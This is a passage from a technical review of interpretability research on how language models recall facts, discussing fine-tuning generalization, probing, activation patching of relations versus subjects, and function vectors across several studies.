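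They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The accuracy of the main model, which had 124 million parameters, depended heavily on how varied the biographies had been.

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
| --- | --- |
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
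| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in different orders | 96.6% |

With only one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it could answer the questions it had been trained on, but not the same questions about other people. The exception was the date of birth, which it got right for 33% of them, probably because the date always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that had seen each person 1,350 times did no better overall.

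To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's state at different points in a biography. When there was only one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 and went to MIT works at Meta". A question that contains only the person's name leaves out the other details the model would need to recall the employer.

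When each person had five varied biographies, the probes could predict all six details almost perfectly right after the person's name. A shared operation requires this, because the name alone then produces a state containing the answers, and fine-tuning only has to teach the model to extract them. The result also resembles the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues found in pretrained models.

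Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some people, whom they called celebrities, and one biography each to the rest. Accuracy on the rest also rose considerably. If every fact had its own link, rewriting one person's biography shouldn't help the model answer questions about another.

### Why the question has to cover the training phrases

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) worked out mathematically when fine-tuning on some facts makes others accessible. Their model has |R| phrases for the same relation, such as "was born in", "comes from" and "is a native of". During pretraining, a common fact appears with K of these phrases and a rare fact with only one. The network's MLP learns to give the answer when given the subject and one of the phrases.

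The fine-tuning questions contain the subject and a marker for the question format, but none of the phrases that express the relation, such as "is a native of". Xu and Chen proved that fine-tuning can make this marker activate the features that the phrases activated before. The marker then does so for every subject, including those that were not in the fine-tuning data. But this works only if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the phrases. If the network learned someone's birthplace from "is a native of", and no fine-tuning fact involves that phrase, the question may not retrieve the birthplace.

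If n is the number of common facts used for fine-tuning, and n is large enough compared with |R|, the share of wrong answers on the remaining facts is at most

|R| × exp(−nK² / 2|R|²)

Suppose there are 10 phrases, each common fact appears with two of them, and fine-tuning uses 500 facts. The limit is then 10 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.05%. If each fact appears with only one phrase, the limit rises to 82%, which guarantees very little. If each fact appears with two of 20 phrases, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Xu and Chen also proved that when nK is too small compared with |R|, the model may keep getting a fixed share of the questions wrong even though it has stored the answers.

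The formula helps explain Allen-Zhu and Li's results. K is squared, so doubling the number of phrasings per fact helps as much as quadrupling the number of questions. But the formula also weakens the case for a shared operation. Xu and Chen's network has fixed subject vectors, so the MLP has to store the facts. Like Huang and colleagues' frozen table, the network can therefore answer questions about people who were not in the fine-tuning data without a shared operation. The stronger evidence in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments is therefore what the probes found at the person's name, although Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test whether the model uses that information.

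Xu and Chen checked the trends in larger networks. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors, and its accuracy on facts not used in fine-tuning rose with the number of phrasings and with the number of questions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. The model answered 26% of new questions correctly after training on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 21% after training on places with few.

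*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) had already given a possible reason for this kind of gap. It includes a proof that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has stored the right one. A wrong answer about a rare entity therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact or an operation that could read it.

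### Using a new fact in an old relation

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models on details that the biographies had stated directly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested whether a model can also combine a new fact with one it learned long before. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had it complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". The right answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best, improved from 9.25 before fine-tuning to 0.00 afterwards.

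The result depended on which layers had stored the new fact. When Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 of the model's 32 layers during training, the model still learned where John Doe lives, but the correct language had an average rank of 6.50 (lower is better). When they froze the last 8 layers instead, the average rank was 0.10. The step from Tokyo to Japanese evidently happens late in the network and can only use a city that earlier layers have supplied. An operation may therefore work on new entities in general but fail on a particular one because training stored the fact in layers too late for the operation to use.

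Feng and colleagues suggest that a model acquires such a step when it is trained on the consequence of a fact it has already learned. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, training on "John Doe speaks Japanese" can strengthen a connection from Tokyo to Japanese. Without that earlier fact, it can only memorise a link between John Doe and Japanese.

One test of whether the mechanism reaches new entities used two made-up relations, "dax" and "wug". Each city was randomly assigned an animal, so if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an earlier draft of the work, reports using 80 names and 20 cities to teach the model the two relations, and 20 new names to test it. For the new names, the model learned only the dax facts and had to work out the wug facts.

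The model did much better on the new names if it had originally learned the dax facts before the wug facts, or both together, than if it had learned the wug facts first. It had learned all the training sentences in each case, so its performance on them didn't show this difference. The same effect appeared in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. Learning the wug facts first still produced a little generalization, which Feng and colleagues couldn't explain.

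They then tried to move the step from one copy of the model to another. They trained OLMo on the dax facts, then on the wug facts, and recorded how the second stage had changed the weights. They trained a second copy on dax facts in which the same 80 people had different cities, and added the recorded change to its weights:

W(graft) = W(new cities) + [W(old cities, then animals) − W(old cities)]

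The change came from training on the old animals, so if it contained only links from people to animals, the second copy should give those animals. If it contained a step from cities to animals, the second copy should give the animals that belong to the new cities. As a control, Feng and colleagues also added the change from a model that had learned the wug facts without knowing any dax facts.

| Second copy of the model | Average rank of the new city's animal | Average rank of the old animal |
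| --- | --- | --- |
| Without any added change | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the change learned after the dax facts | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control change | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The change carried over a step that works for people whose new cities were not used to create it. This is good causal evidence that a large language model can learn a step that works the same way for different people. The model had also memorised some of the old pairs, since the old animals rose from 8.55 to 3.30. It learned both the step and these pairs from the same sentences, in the same weights.

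The model uses the same step for different people, but it may not use the same step for different cities. Feng and colleagues chose the animal for each city at random, so the model had to store 20 links from cities to animals, and the test used the same 20 cities. The part of the model that maps Tokyo to "tiger" could therefore be a lookup table.

### Which known facts support new ones?

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, instead kept the subjects familiar and invented the relation. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal. If "crab" replaces Europe, it becomes the answer for both Paris and Munich. They trained the model on the animals for some places, using sentences about emblems in a fictional book, and tested it on other places. They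 never showed it the rule linking the animals to the continents.

To predict which relations would generalize, they trained a linear classifier to identify the original answer from the subject's state in the model before fine-tuning, and tested it on unseen subjects. They also measured how well the model could recall the original facts when prompted for them.

The study covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8-27B. In every model, the classifier's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new relation generalized, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. These correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of text. Recall predicted generalization less well. Its correlations were between 0.63 and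 0.74, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after they controlled for the classifier's accuracy.

Some of this is unsurprising, because learning to put Paris under "crab" and Tokyo under "zebra" is itself a classification task and should be easier when a simple classifier can already separate the two groups. The comparison with recall is more informative. Mehri and Schütze call facts "inert" if the model can state them but can't build on them in this way. If the model read all its facts from the subject's state through the same kind of linear step, it should generally be able to build on the facts it can recall. Inert facts would make more sense if the model stored some answers in a table that it uses only for the original question, although a nonlinear readout could have the same effect.

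Some of the models' mistakes also matched the classifier's answers. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into the continent it stood for. They then divided the mistakes among several possible explanations. The classifier's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The classifier therefore explained more of the mistakes than recall did, but most of them had some other cause.

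The method needs at least five subjects for each answer, so it can't test capitals, since almost every country has a different one. It works best for broad categories like continents, which are also the easiest to guess.

### Guessing from the name

A model can correctly guess facts about people it knows nothing about. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of Astrid Lindgren, who was born in Sweden. A model may know this, or it may infer it from her Swedish-sounding name. The inference applies the same procedure to every name, including invented ones, so it would look like a shared operation in a test with new entities. It is one in a sense, but it doesn't recall anything about Lindgren.

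The problem affects some of the best-known studies of recall. Meng and colleagues based their causal tracing on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and Geva and colleagues used prompts from the same collection. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the 1,209 prompts were likely to involve such shortcuts. In 365 prompts, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

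A method called PRISM sorts a model's answers into four groups, and was applied to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. To count as exact recall, an answer must be correct, concern a well-known subject, and be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. It must also show no sign of a shortcut, such as a revealing name, an overlap between the subject and the answer, or a wording that favours the same answer for any subject. The shortcut group uses invented subjects, about whom the model could not have memorised anything. The other two groups are uncertain guesses and ordinary text that doesn't call for a fact.

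The groups relied on different parts of the network. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token were decisive only for exact recall. For guesses, the late layers at the last position of the prompt mattered most. No single position stood out for shortcuts, though further tests suggested that the answer comes from MLPs at the last position. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the answer's probability by 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but had hardly any effect for shortcuts.

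The shortcut group also included answers that depend only on the wording, such as "London" after "was born in". These may have hidden the effect of the names, which could explain why the model oddly seemed to infer Sweden from a name without reading the name. The filters also can show only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it, and Saynova and colleagues noticed some doubtful cases that the filters had missed.

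In a sample with equal parts exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject stood out again, as they had in Meng and colleagues' results. Yet these MLPs were not decisive for two thirds of the answers in the sample. An average over correct answers can therefore suggest a single mechanism for all of them when that mechanism applies to only a minority.

Such cues can't explain the results on invented people, because Allen-Zhu and Li assigned the facts at random, as did Feng and colleagues. But they could explain part of the results on real entities. Mehri and Schütze's relations include a town's region and its country's official language, and the spelling of the town's name is often enough to guess both. A linear classifier or a fine-tuned model could therefore use the spelling without having any information about the particular town. Controlling for how often the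 town appears in texts doesn't rule this out.

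## Can patching change the relation while the subject stays the same?

The idea that a language model computes something like get_capital(x) comes from an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced the notation. They recorded the output of one MLP, a single vector, while a model was naming the capital of Poland, then inserted it into a run on meaningless text containing the word "China". "Beijing" moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. If one vector works for both countries, the model seems to represent "capital of" separately from the country.

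### The vector from the Poland prompt

Merullo and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt, in six models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. One prompt gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 Medium, whose 24 layers are numbered from 0, the top word was the fragment "St" at layer 14, "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They call the "Poland" stage argument formation and the "Warsaw" stage function application, because the input to get_capital appears before its output. Most of the models showed the same sequence when they put verbs into the past tense or capitalised words, with the switch from input to output about two thirds of the way through the network.

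In GPT-2 Medium, the switch to "Warsaw" happened when the MLP in layer 19 added its output, a vector o, to the residual stream. To test whether o works for other countries, the experiment used texts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition leads the model to predict "China", but nothing in the text suggests capitals. The experiment replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with o and measured the rank of "Beijing" among the model's predictions.

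Across all the countries, the capital's average rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd. This average uses reciprocal ranks, so the top places count most. The capital became the model's top answer in 21.3% of cases. In a separate test on US state capitals, the average rank improved from 17th to 4th. In about 37% of the country cases, the vector had no real effect, and the top word usually remained the country's name. Sometimes the top word was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

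The same procedure made the capitalised word the top answer in 53.5% of cases and the past-tense form the top answer in only 7.8%. For the colour words used in the capitalisation task, the gain didn't come only from removing the MLPs' original outputs. The model got 4.5% of the answers right without the top third of its MLPs and 29.5% with the vector in their place, compared with 41% for the intact model. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it reduced accuracy to zero.

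The vector from the Poland prompt may encode more than the relation. When asked for a capital without an example, GPT-2 Medium tends to start a full sentence, so the capital was its next word only 5.6% of the time. Inserting the vector o raised this to 33%. Since the question already asked for the capital, the vector probably helped by making the model answer with just the name.

The results are weaker outside GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-J, the procedure worked well for capitalising words but had only a slight effect on capital cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may use a less general solution, or that they hadn't found the right layers to patch.

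They also concluded that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, in which every subject has a different answer. They didn't patch the additional relations, so this conclusion is based on the order in which words appear. When they asked for a country's language or a person's nationality, the subject's name hardly rose in the ranking before the answer appeared, although GPT-2 Medium got more than 70% of these questions right. Noun plurals, which they count as one-to-one, showed the pattern only sometimes.

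### What a constant vector can and cannot do

Let x be the state at the last position and E the matrix that turns the final state into a score for every word. If we add o at the very end of the network, and ignore normalization for now, the scores are

E(x + o) = Ex + Eo

Eo contains one number for each word in the vocabulary, and these numbers don't depend on x. The vector can therefore raise the scores of all capitals and lower those of all country names, but it adds as much to the score of "Beijing" when the text is about Poland as when it is about China.

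Comparing two capitals makes this clearer. The lead of "Beijing" over "Vienna" is

(score of Beijing in Ex − score of Vienna in Ex) + (score of Beijing in Eo − score of Vienna in Eo)

The second bracket is the same for every country. If the model ranks Beijing first for China and Vienna first for Austria, the difference must come from the first bracket. Whatever ties China to Beijing is therefore already in x, in a form that E can use.

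This could produce both the successes and the mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that o adds 3 to the score of every capital and subtracts 4 from the score of every country's name.

| Word | China: before | China: after | Armenia: before | Armenia: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The country's name | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Its capital | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Vienna | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The model's hidden state for China already ranks Beijing above other capitals, so Beijing comes first once the vector has raised the scores of all capitals. The hidden state for Armenia doesn't rank Yerevan above the others, and the same vector puts Vienna first. Merullo and colleagues similarly suspect that many of the failures involve countries whose capitals the model has learned poorly.

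Their results for verbs also fit this explanation. No general rule turns "go" into "went", yet the vector helped irregular verbs about as much as regular ones. The average rank improved from 6th to 3rd for irregular verbs and from 7th to 3rd for regular verbs. A constant vector can do this if it makes past-tense forms more likely in general and the state for "go" already makes "went" more likely than other past-tense forms.

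The vector therefore works like the relation's votes in the voting design of Nichani and colleagues. It also resembles the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which relation heads raise many plausible answers at once. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar constant term that distinguishes capitals from largest cities. But the derivation doesn't explain why the mechanism would be limited to one-to-one relations. The states for France and Monaco can both favour "French", so a vector that raises all languages would work for both.

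The real network differs from the derivation in two ways. First, GPT-2 normalizes the final state before multiplying it by E. It subtracts the average of the state's numbers, divides by their spread, then applies a fixed scaling and shift. The spread depends on x, so o can have a larger effect for one country than for another. But the division scales everything o contributes by the same factor, so o still changes the words' scores in the same proportions.

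The second difference may matter more. The patch replaced MLP outputs from layer 18 on, but the attention heads in the later layers still ran. One of these heads could respond to o by fetching information about the capital from the word "China" earlier in the text. The effect would then depend on the country, and the simple sum would no longer describe it.

Another result from Merullo and colleagues suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Inserting o at any single layer from 18 on improved the capital's rank by about the same amount, though not enough to make it the top answer. No attention follows the MLP in the last layer, so the derivation holds there apart from normalization. If later heads caused most of the improvement, patching the last layer should help much less than patching layer 18.

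Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, built a mathematical model of this kind of addition. In a simplified case with two countries, let the vector a stand for the relation and the vector b for what distinguishes one country from the other. The countries' vectors are 0.1a + b and 0.1a − b, and their capitals' vectors are a + b and a − b. Adding a to the first country gives 1.1a + b. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, the dot product of this sum is 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 with the right capital and 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 with the wrong one.

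They proved that a small transformer can learn to extract a by gradient descent when it trains on question-and-answer sentences. But they assumed from the start that a country and its capital share the same b. The theory therefore explains how a model could learn to add a relation vector, and takes the link between China and Beijing as given. (Bu and colleagues themselves limit their account to some facts with one-word answers.)

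### An MLP that points from countries to capitals

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) examined how the country reaches the last position and what the MLP then adds. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 15 countries in 15 differently worded prompts.

Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, had the largest positive effects on the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country and copy its name to the last position. The head in layer 9 also does part of the recall. When Lv and colleagues applied its weights to the states of countries, the correct capitals were among the five highest-scoring words. Some capitals still appeared there when the researchers used the countries' raw input vectors. Because the head's output depends on the country, it is a better candidate for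 get_capital(x) than a constant vector, though 15 well-known countries are a small sample. The head was inactive when the model had to name the developer of a product.

In layer 10, the capital overtakes the country's name, and the change happens at the MLP. Yet the logit lens shows neither countries nor capitals in the MLP's output. To see what the MLP does, Lv and colleagues approximated its output m as a weighted sum of what the attention heads had just written and the state r at the start of the layer, plus a constant:

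m ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂a₁₂ + wᵣr

Here a₁ to a₁₂ are the outputs of the twelve heads, and each weight w is a single number. The weights and the vector b are the same for all prompts. Replacing the MLPs with these approximations changed the model's predictions only slightly.

They then found that, in the plane defined by the output vectors for a country and its capital, b pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would mean the same direction). On this account, the model applies the function by adding b to a state that already contains the country. Since b is the same for every country, it has the same limit as the vector from the Poland prompt. It can move the state from countries towards capitals, but the choice of capital has to come from elsewhere, such as the head in layer 9.

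The similarity of 0.946 is also less striking than it looks, because it corresponds to an angle of about 19°, and a random direction in a plane falls that close to a given one about a tenth of the time. The recurrence of the pattern is more convincing. The similarity was 0.944 when the country came before the word "capital" in the prompt, and between 0.77 and 0.88 in two layers of Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 Medium, the highest similarity in any layer was 0.66.

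OPT-1.3B behaved differently. On a prompt about the capital of England, the constant in one late MLP pointed from "England" towards "not", as if the sentence were to continue "is not…". Its similarity to the direction from "England" to "London" was only 0.1. Lv and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine each such MLP individually.

### Patching the relation before the subject arrives

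A vector inserted in the last few layers can do little more than add to the output tokens' scores. If the patch is made in the middle of the network, later layers can still combine the new relation with the subject. These experiments rely on Geva and colleagues' finding that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. A patch at the right depth should therefore bring in the donor's relation without its subject.

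Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested whether patching can change the relation but keep the subject, using chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Their prompts put the subject first, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". They copied the states at the last position of a donor prompt, from the first layer up to a chosen layer, into a receiver prompt with a different subject and relation. In the capitals test, for example, the donor prompt might be about the capital of France and the receiver prompt about the currency of Germany. The answer "Berlin" would show that the patch transferred only the relation, while "Paris" would show that it also transferred the donor's subject.

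When the patch ended between layers 9 and 17, the model gave the capital of the receiver's country 88.3% of the time and the donor's answer 3.5% of the time. When it ended in layers 18 to 32, the model gave the receiver's capital 3.3% of the time and the donor's answer 94.1% of the time. Nine other relations, including athletes' sports and countries' currencies, showed the same reversal.

Agarwal's 2026 study, which the first section cited for the order in which relation and subject take effect, used four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. It covered eight families of prompts, which ask for countries' capitals, countries' official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. Each family has 12 to 33 prompts, all with the relation before the subject, as in "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced the whole state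 at the last position in a single layer, and repeated this for every other layer.

The first two tests each change either the relation or the subject. In relation transfer, the donor and receiver have the same subject but different relations. If the receiver is capital(France) and the donor is language(France), the patch succeeds when the model answers "French". In subject transfer, which Agarwal calls entity transfer, only the subject differs. If the receiver is capital(France) and the donor is capital(Japan), the patch succeeds when the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal defines the onset of each kind of transfer as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 40% and stays above it in the next tested layer.

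In the relation transfer test, "French" is also the donor's own answer, so the patch might have copied the finished answer instead of the relation. Agarwal therefore ran a control in which the donor has a different subject, such as language(Japan).

### One patch, step by step

Suppose we run Llama-3-8B on the donor prompt "The official language of Japan is" and save the state at "is" after layer 14. We then run the model on "The capital of France is", replace the state at "is" after layer 14 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. The patch leaves the state at "France" unchanged, and the word "Japan" isn't in this second prompt.

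| Answer | What it indicates |
| --- | --- |
| Paris | The patch didn't change the question |
| French | The donor's relation now applies to the receiver's subject |
| Japanese | The patch brought along the donor's answer |

In 79% of the prompts that Agarwal patched this way, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject, as it did when it answered "French". It never gave the donor's answer. At layer 14, the state at "is" evidently contains the request for a language but not yet enough about Japan to determine the answer. The later layers take the subject, France, from the receiver's prompt.

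If we make the same patch at layer 24, the answer is typically "Japanese". By then the donor's state already contains the information about Japan, and few layers remain for France to influence the answer.

The pattern was the same in all four models. The success and copying rates below come from the layer where the relation patch worked best.

| Model (number of layers) | Relation onset | Subject onset | Best layer | Donor's relation, receiver's subject | Donor's answer copied |
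| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 6 | 18 | 14 | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 10 | 20 | 14 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 16 | 32 | 26 | 81% | 0% |
| Phi-2 (32) | 14 | 24 | 20 | 86% | 11% |

The relation came first in every model at all four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was 12 layers at 40% but only 4 at 50%.

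Agarwal's competition test again uses a donor that differs from the receiver in both relation and subject, to see which of the two determines the answer. The relation determined it in the middle layers, and the donor's subject did in the late ones. The crossover came at layer 18 in both Llama models, layer 32 in Qwen and layer 24 in Phi-2, within two layers of the subject's onset. This test and the wrong-subject control use the same kind of patch, so we would expect them to agree, though Agarwal treats their agreement as converging evidence.

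Other controls are more informative. Patching in random noise produced almost no answers of either kind. Donors from unrelated prompts almost never changed the relation in a meaningful way (at most 3% of cases), so the middle-layer result isn't an effect that any disturbance would produce. In the late layers, though, unrelated donors overwrote the answer more than 90% of the time. This is expected, because the last state alone determines the next word, so replacing it has to reproduce the donor's answer. The important fact about subject transfer is therefore how late it begins.

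Agarwal also patched the subject token. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer to Japan's 90% to 100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for a patch at the last position. In the late layers, the patch at the last position was the more effective one. Agarwal concludes that the model has the information about the subject early and only routes it late. But the earliest of these patches amount to replacing the word "France" with "Japan", so they don't show that the state already contains anything about Japan's capital or language.

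Agarwal's last experiment adds a single direction instead of patching the whole state. This direction is the average difference between the states for two relations on the same subjects. Adding it in the middle layers changed the relation as intended 62% to 77% of the time, while similar directions for changing the subject worked 1% to 25% of the time. So a constant vector can be enough to switch the relation in these models. Unlike the vector from the Poland prompt, this one is added early enough for later layers to respond differently to different subjects.

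### How general the result is

The evidence for relation transfer is narrower than the eight families make it look. A relation can be swapped only between families that take the same kind of subject, which leaves three pairs: the two families about countries, the two about verbs, and the opposites and comparatives of adjectives. Plurals and chemical symbols can't be paired. The rates in the control fit a total of 132 prompts, exactly the number in the six paired families, and half of those prompts are about countries. Capitals and languages therefore seem to be the only arbitrary facts in the relation test. The rest are opposites and word forms, many of which follow a rule.

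Wang and colleagues found the opposite order for word forms. When a model had to give a past tense or a comparative, the subject affected the last position from the first layer, and the relation's influence grew only gradually. They added noise to part of the prompt and restored individual states, whereas Agarwal swapped states between prompts. This difference in method may explain some of the disagreement. Agarwal's onset figures also average over families, so a clear result for countries could hide a reversed order for verbs.

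Word order also affects the gap between relation and subject. The gap was clear in Wang and colleagues' usual prompts, which put the subject first. In prompts that put the relation first, such as "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation still came at an earlier layer than the subject, but the gap was much smaller. Agarwal's prompts also put the relation first, yet the gap was 10 to 16 layers. The gap therefore seems to depend on the method and the model too. The evidence that patching can move the relation without the subject is stronger than the evidence for any particular timing.

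### Table entry or operation?

These patches rule out the possibility that the model treats "capital of France" as one indivisible key. In the France example, the relation reaches the last position as a separate signal, which the remaining layers can combine with a country that the donor prompt never mentioned.

It's still unclear how the model combines the signal with France because, as in the toy example with four countries, a two-part-key table, a shared operation and the voting design would all produce "French".

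The relation comes first in Agarwal's prompts, so the model computed the state at "France" after reading "The capital of". The patched model still answered with the language. If it reads this answer from the state at "France", subject enrichment must have put the language there even though the question was about the capital. That would help settle whether enrichment depends on the question, at least for a few famous countries.

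Some evidence supports this reading. Hochman and colleagues froze the subject's state at an early-middle layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the models still gave the right answer for most of the facts studied. The subject's state therefore often holds enough information by the time the relation takes effect. But that information could include the word "French", or it could only identify France clearly enough for a later MLP to look up the language.

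Patching also works for relations that no simple formula seems to capture. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted the relation "CEO" into questions about something else, and the model named the company's CEO 79.5% of the time, not far below the 86.5% for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps matched GPT-J's answers about CEOs only 6% of the time. The models differ, and Wang and colleagues kept only facts that their models could recall, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if a relation can be portable without a good linear map, successful patching is poor evidence for a simple shared readout. (When the prompt contained nothing but the subject, inserting the relation worked nearly as well as asking the full question for most relations, but noticeably less well for CEOs and constellations.)

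A similar patch works even when the model can't have stored the answer. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 models on tasks where the answer usually appears in the text, such as a short story followed by a question. When the donor's question is about the city in its story and the receiver's is about the main character's name, patching a middle layer at the last position makes the model give the city in the receiver's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the patched model kept more than 70% of the original probability of the correct answer.

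The details of the stories vary, so the model could not look them up in a table of facts in its weights. It must have a general way of finding a city in a text. (Merullo and colleagues found that models depend much less on late MLPs when the answer is already in the prompt, so recall from memory may work differently.) A relation patch therefore succeeds where the model needs a general procedure, but it would also succeed in the toy table, which has none.

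This ambiguity would remain with more subjects or more relations of the same kind, because a table containing the new facts would also pass. It would also remain with a more selective patch, such as a function vector, which is built from the outputs of a few attention heads instead of the whole state. An experiment that separates the accounts would have to patch the relation for a subject whose answer is in the subject's internal state but not in the weights.

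## Does a transplanted relation vector carry the relation itself?

A patch that replaces the whole state at the last position also copies everything else in that state, such as the expected form of the answer. A function vector is more selective because it is built from only a few attention heads. Adding it while the model processes another prompt makes the model perform a task. If the vector contains only the relation, it should work in any format or language, and a vector for the wrong relation should not have the same effect.

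### How to build a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method. For capitals in GPT-J, it works like this:

1. Run 100 prompts that each list ten countries with their capitals and end with another country. Record the output of each of the model's 448 attention heads at the last token, and average it over the prompts. The countries vary, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
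2. Corrupt the prompts by shuffling the capitals, so that Japan may come with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The examples no longer show which relation applies, and the right answer becomes less likely.
3. Run a corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.
4. Do this for every head on 18 tasks, with 25 corrupted prompts per task. Pick the ten heads with the highest average scores.
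5. Add up the average outputs of these ten heads on the capitals prompts. The sum is the function vector for capitals.
6. Give the model a country without any examples, and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token after layer 9.

The same ten heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average, but the sum of the ten outputs had a large effect in the models of the time. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: capitals, antonyms, plurals, past tenses, capitalisation and translation into French. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

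| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The gains with shuffled examples are better evidence that the vector carries a relation than the gains without examples, because shuffled examples already show the format and the kind of answer. Without examples, part of the gain could come from the format alone, as with the vector from the Poland prompt.

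GPT-J got 83% of capitals right with the vector and no examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the vector it named Amsterdam. Across countries, GPT-J named the right capital within ten tokens of this opening 72% of the time with the vector and 7% without it.

### More than a vote for capitals

The vector that Merullo and colleagues took from the Poland prompt could do little more than favour capitals in general. A function vector, by contrast, has its strongest effect in the early and middle layers and almost none in the last third of the network, so it seems to depend on what later layers do with it.

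Through the logit lens, the function vector for capitals gives the highest scores to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. If the vector only added these scores to the model's output, it would raise these cities most for every country. But when the country was South Africa, the vector made the first token of "Pretoria" about 110 times as likely and "London" only about 4 times as likely, so the model must have combined the vector with the country.

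The vector didn't single out the capital very sharply, though. The first tokens of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" became about 67 and 55 times as likely, and for Syria it also made Raqqa and Aleppo much more likely. This fits Christ and colleagues' view that models often extract a broad property, here something like "city in this country".

Todd and colleagues also built imitation vectors that favour the same 100 top words as the real ones. With these, the model got only 5% of antonyms right, compared with 48% with the real vector. It got 58% of capitals right, compared with 83%, so much of the real vector's effect on capitals may come from favouring capital cities.

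Function vectors can also follow a cycle, which a constant offset between words can't do. The vector for "next item" turned Sunday into Monday and z into a, and the one for "previous item" turned Sunday into Saturday and z into y. (Some function vectors can also be added and subtracted to produce new tasks.) But a lookup table with a two-part key could also give these outputs, as with patches of the whole state.

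### Changing the format or the language

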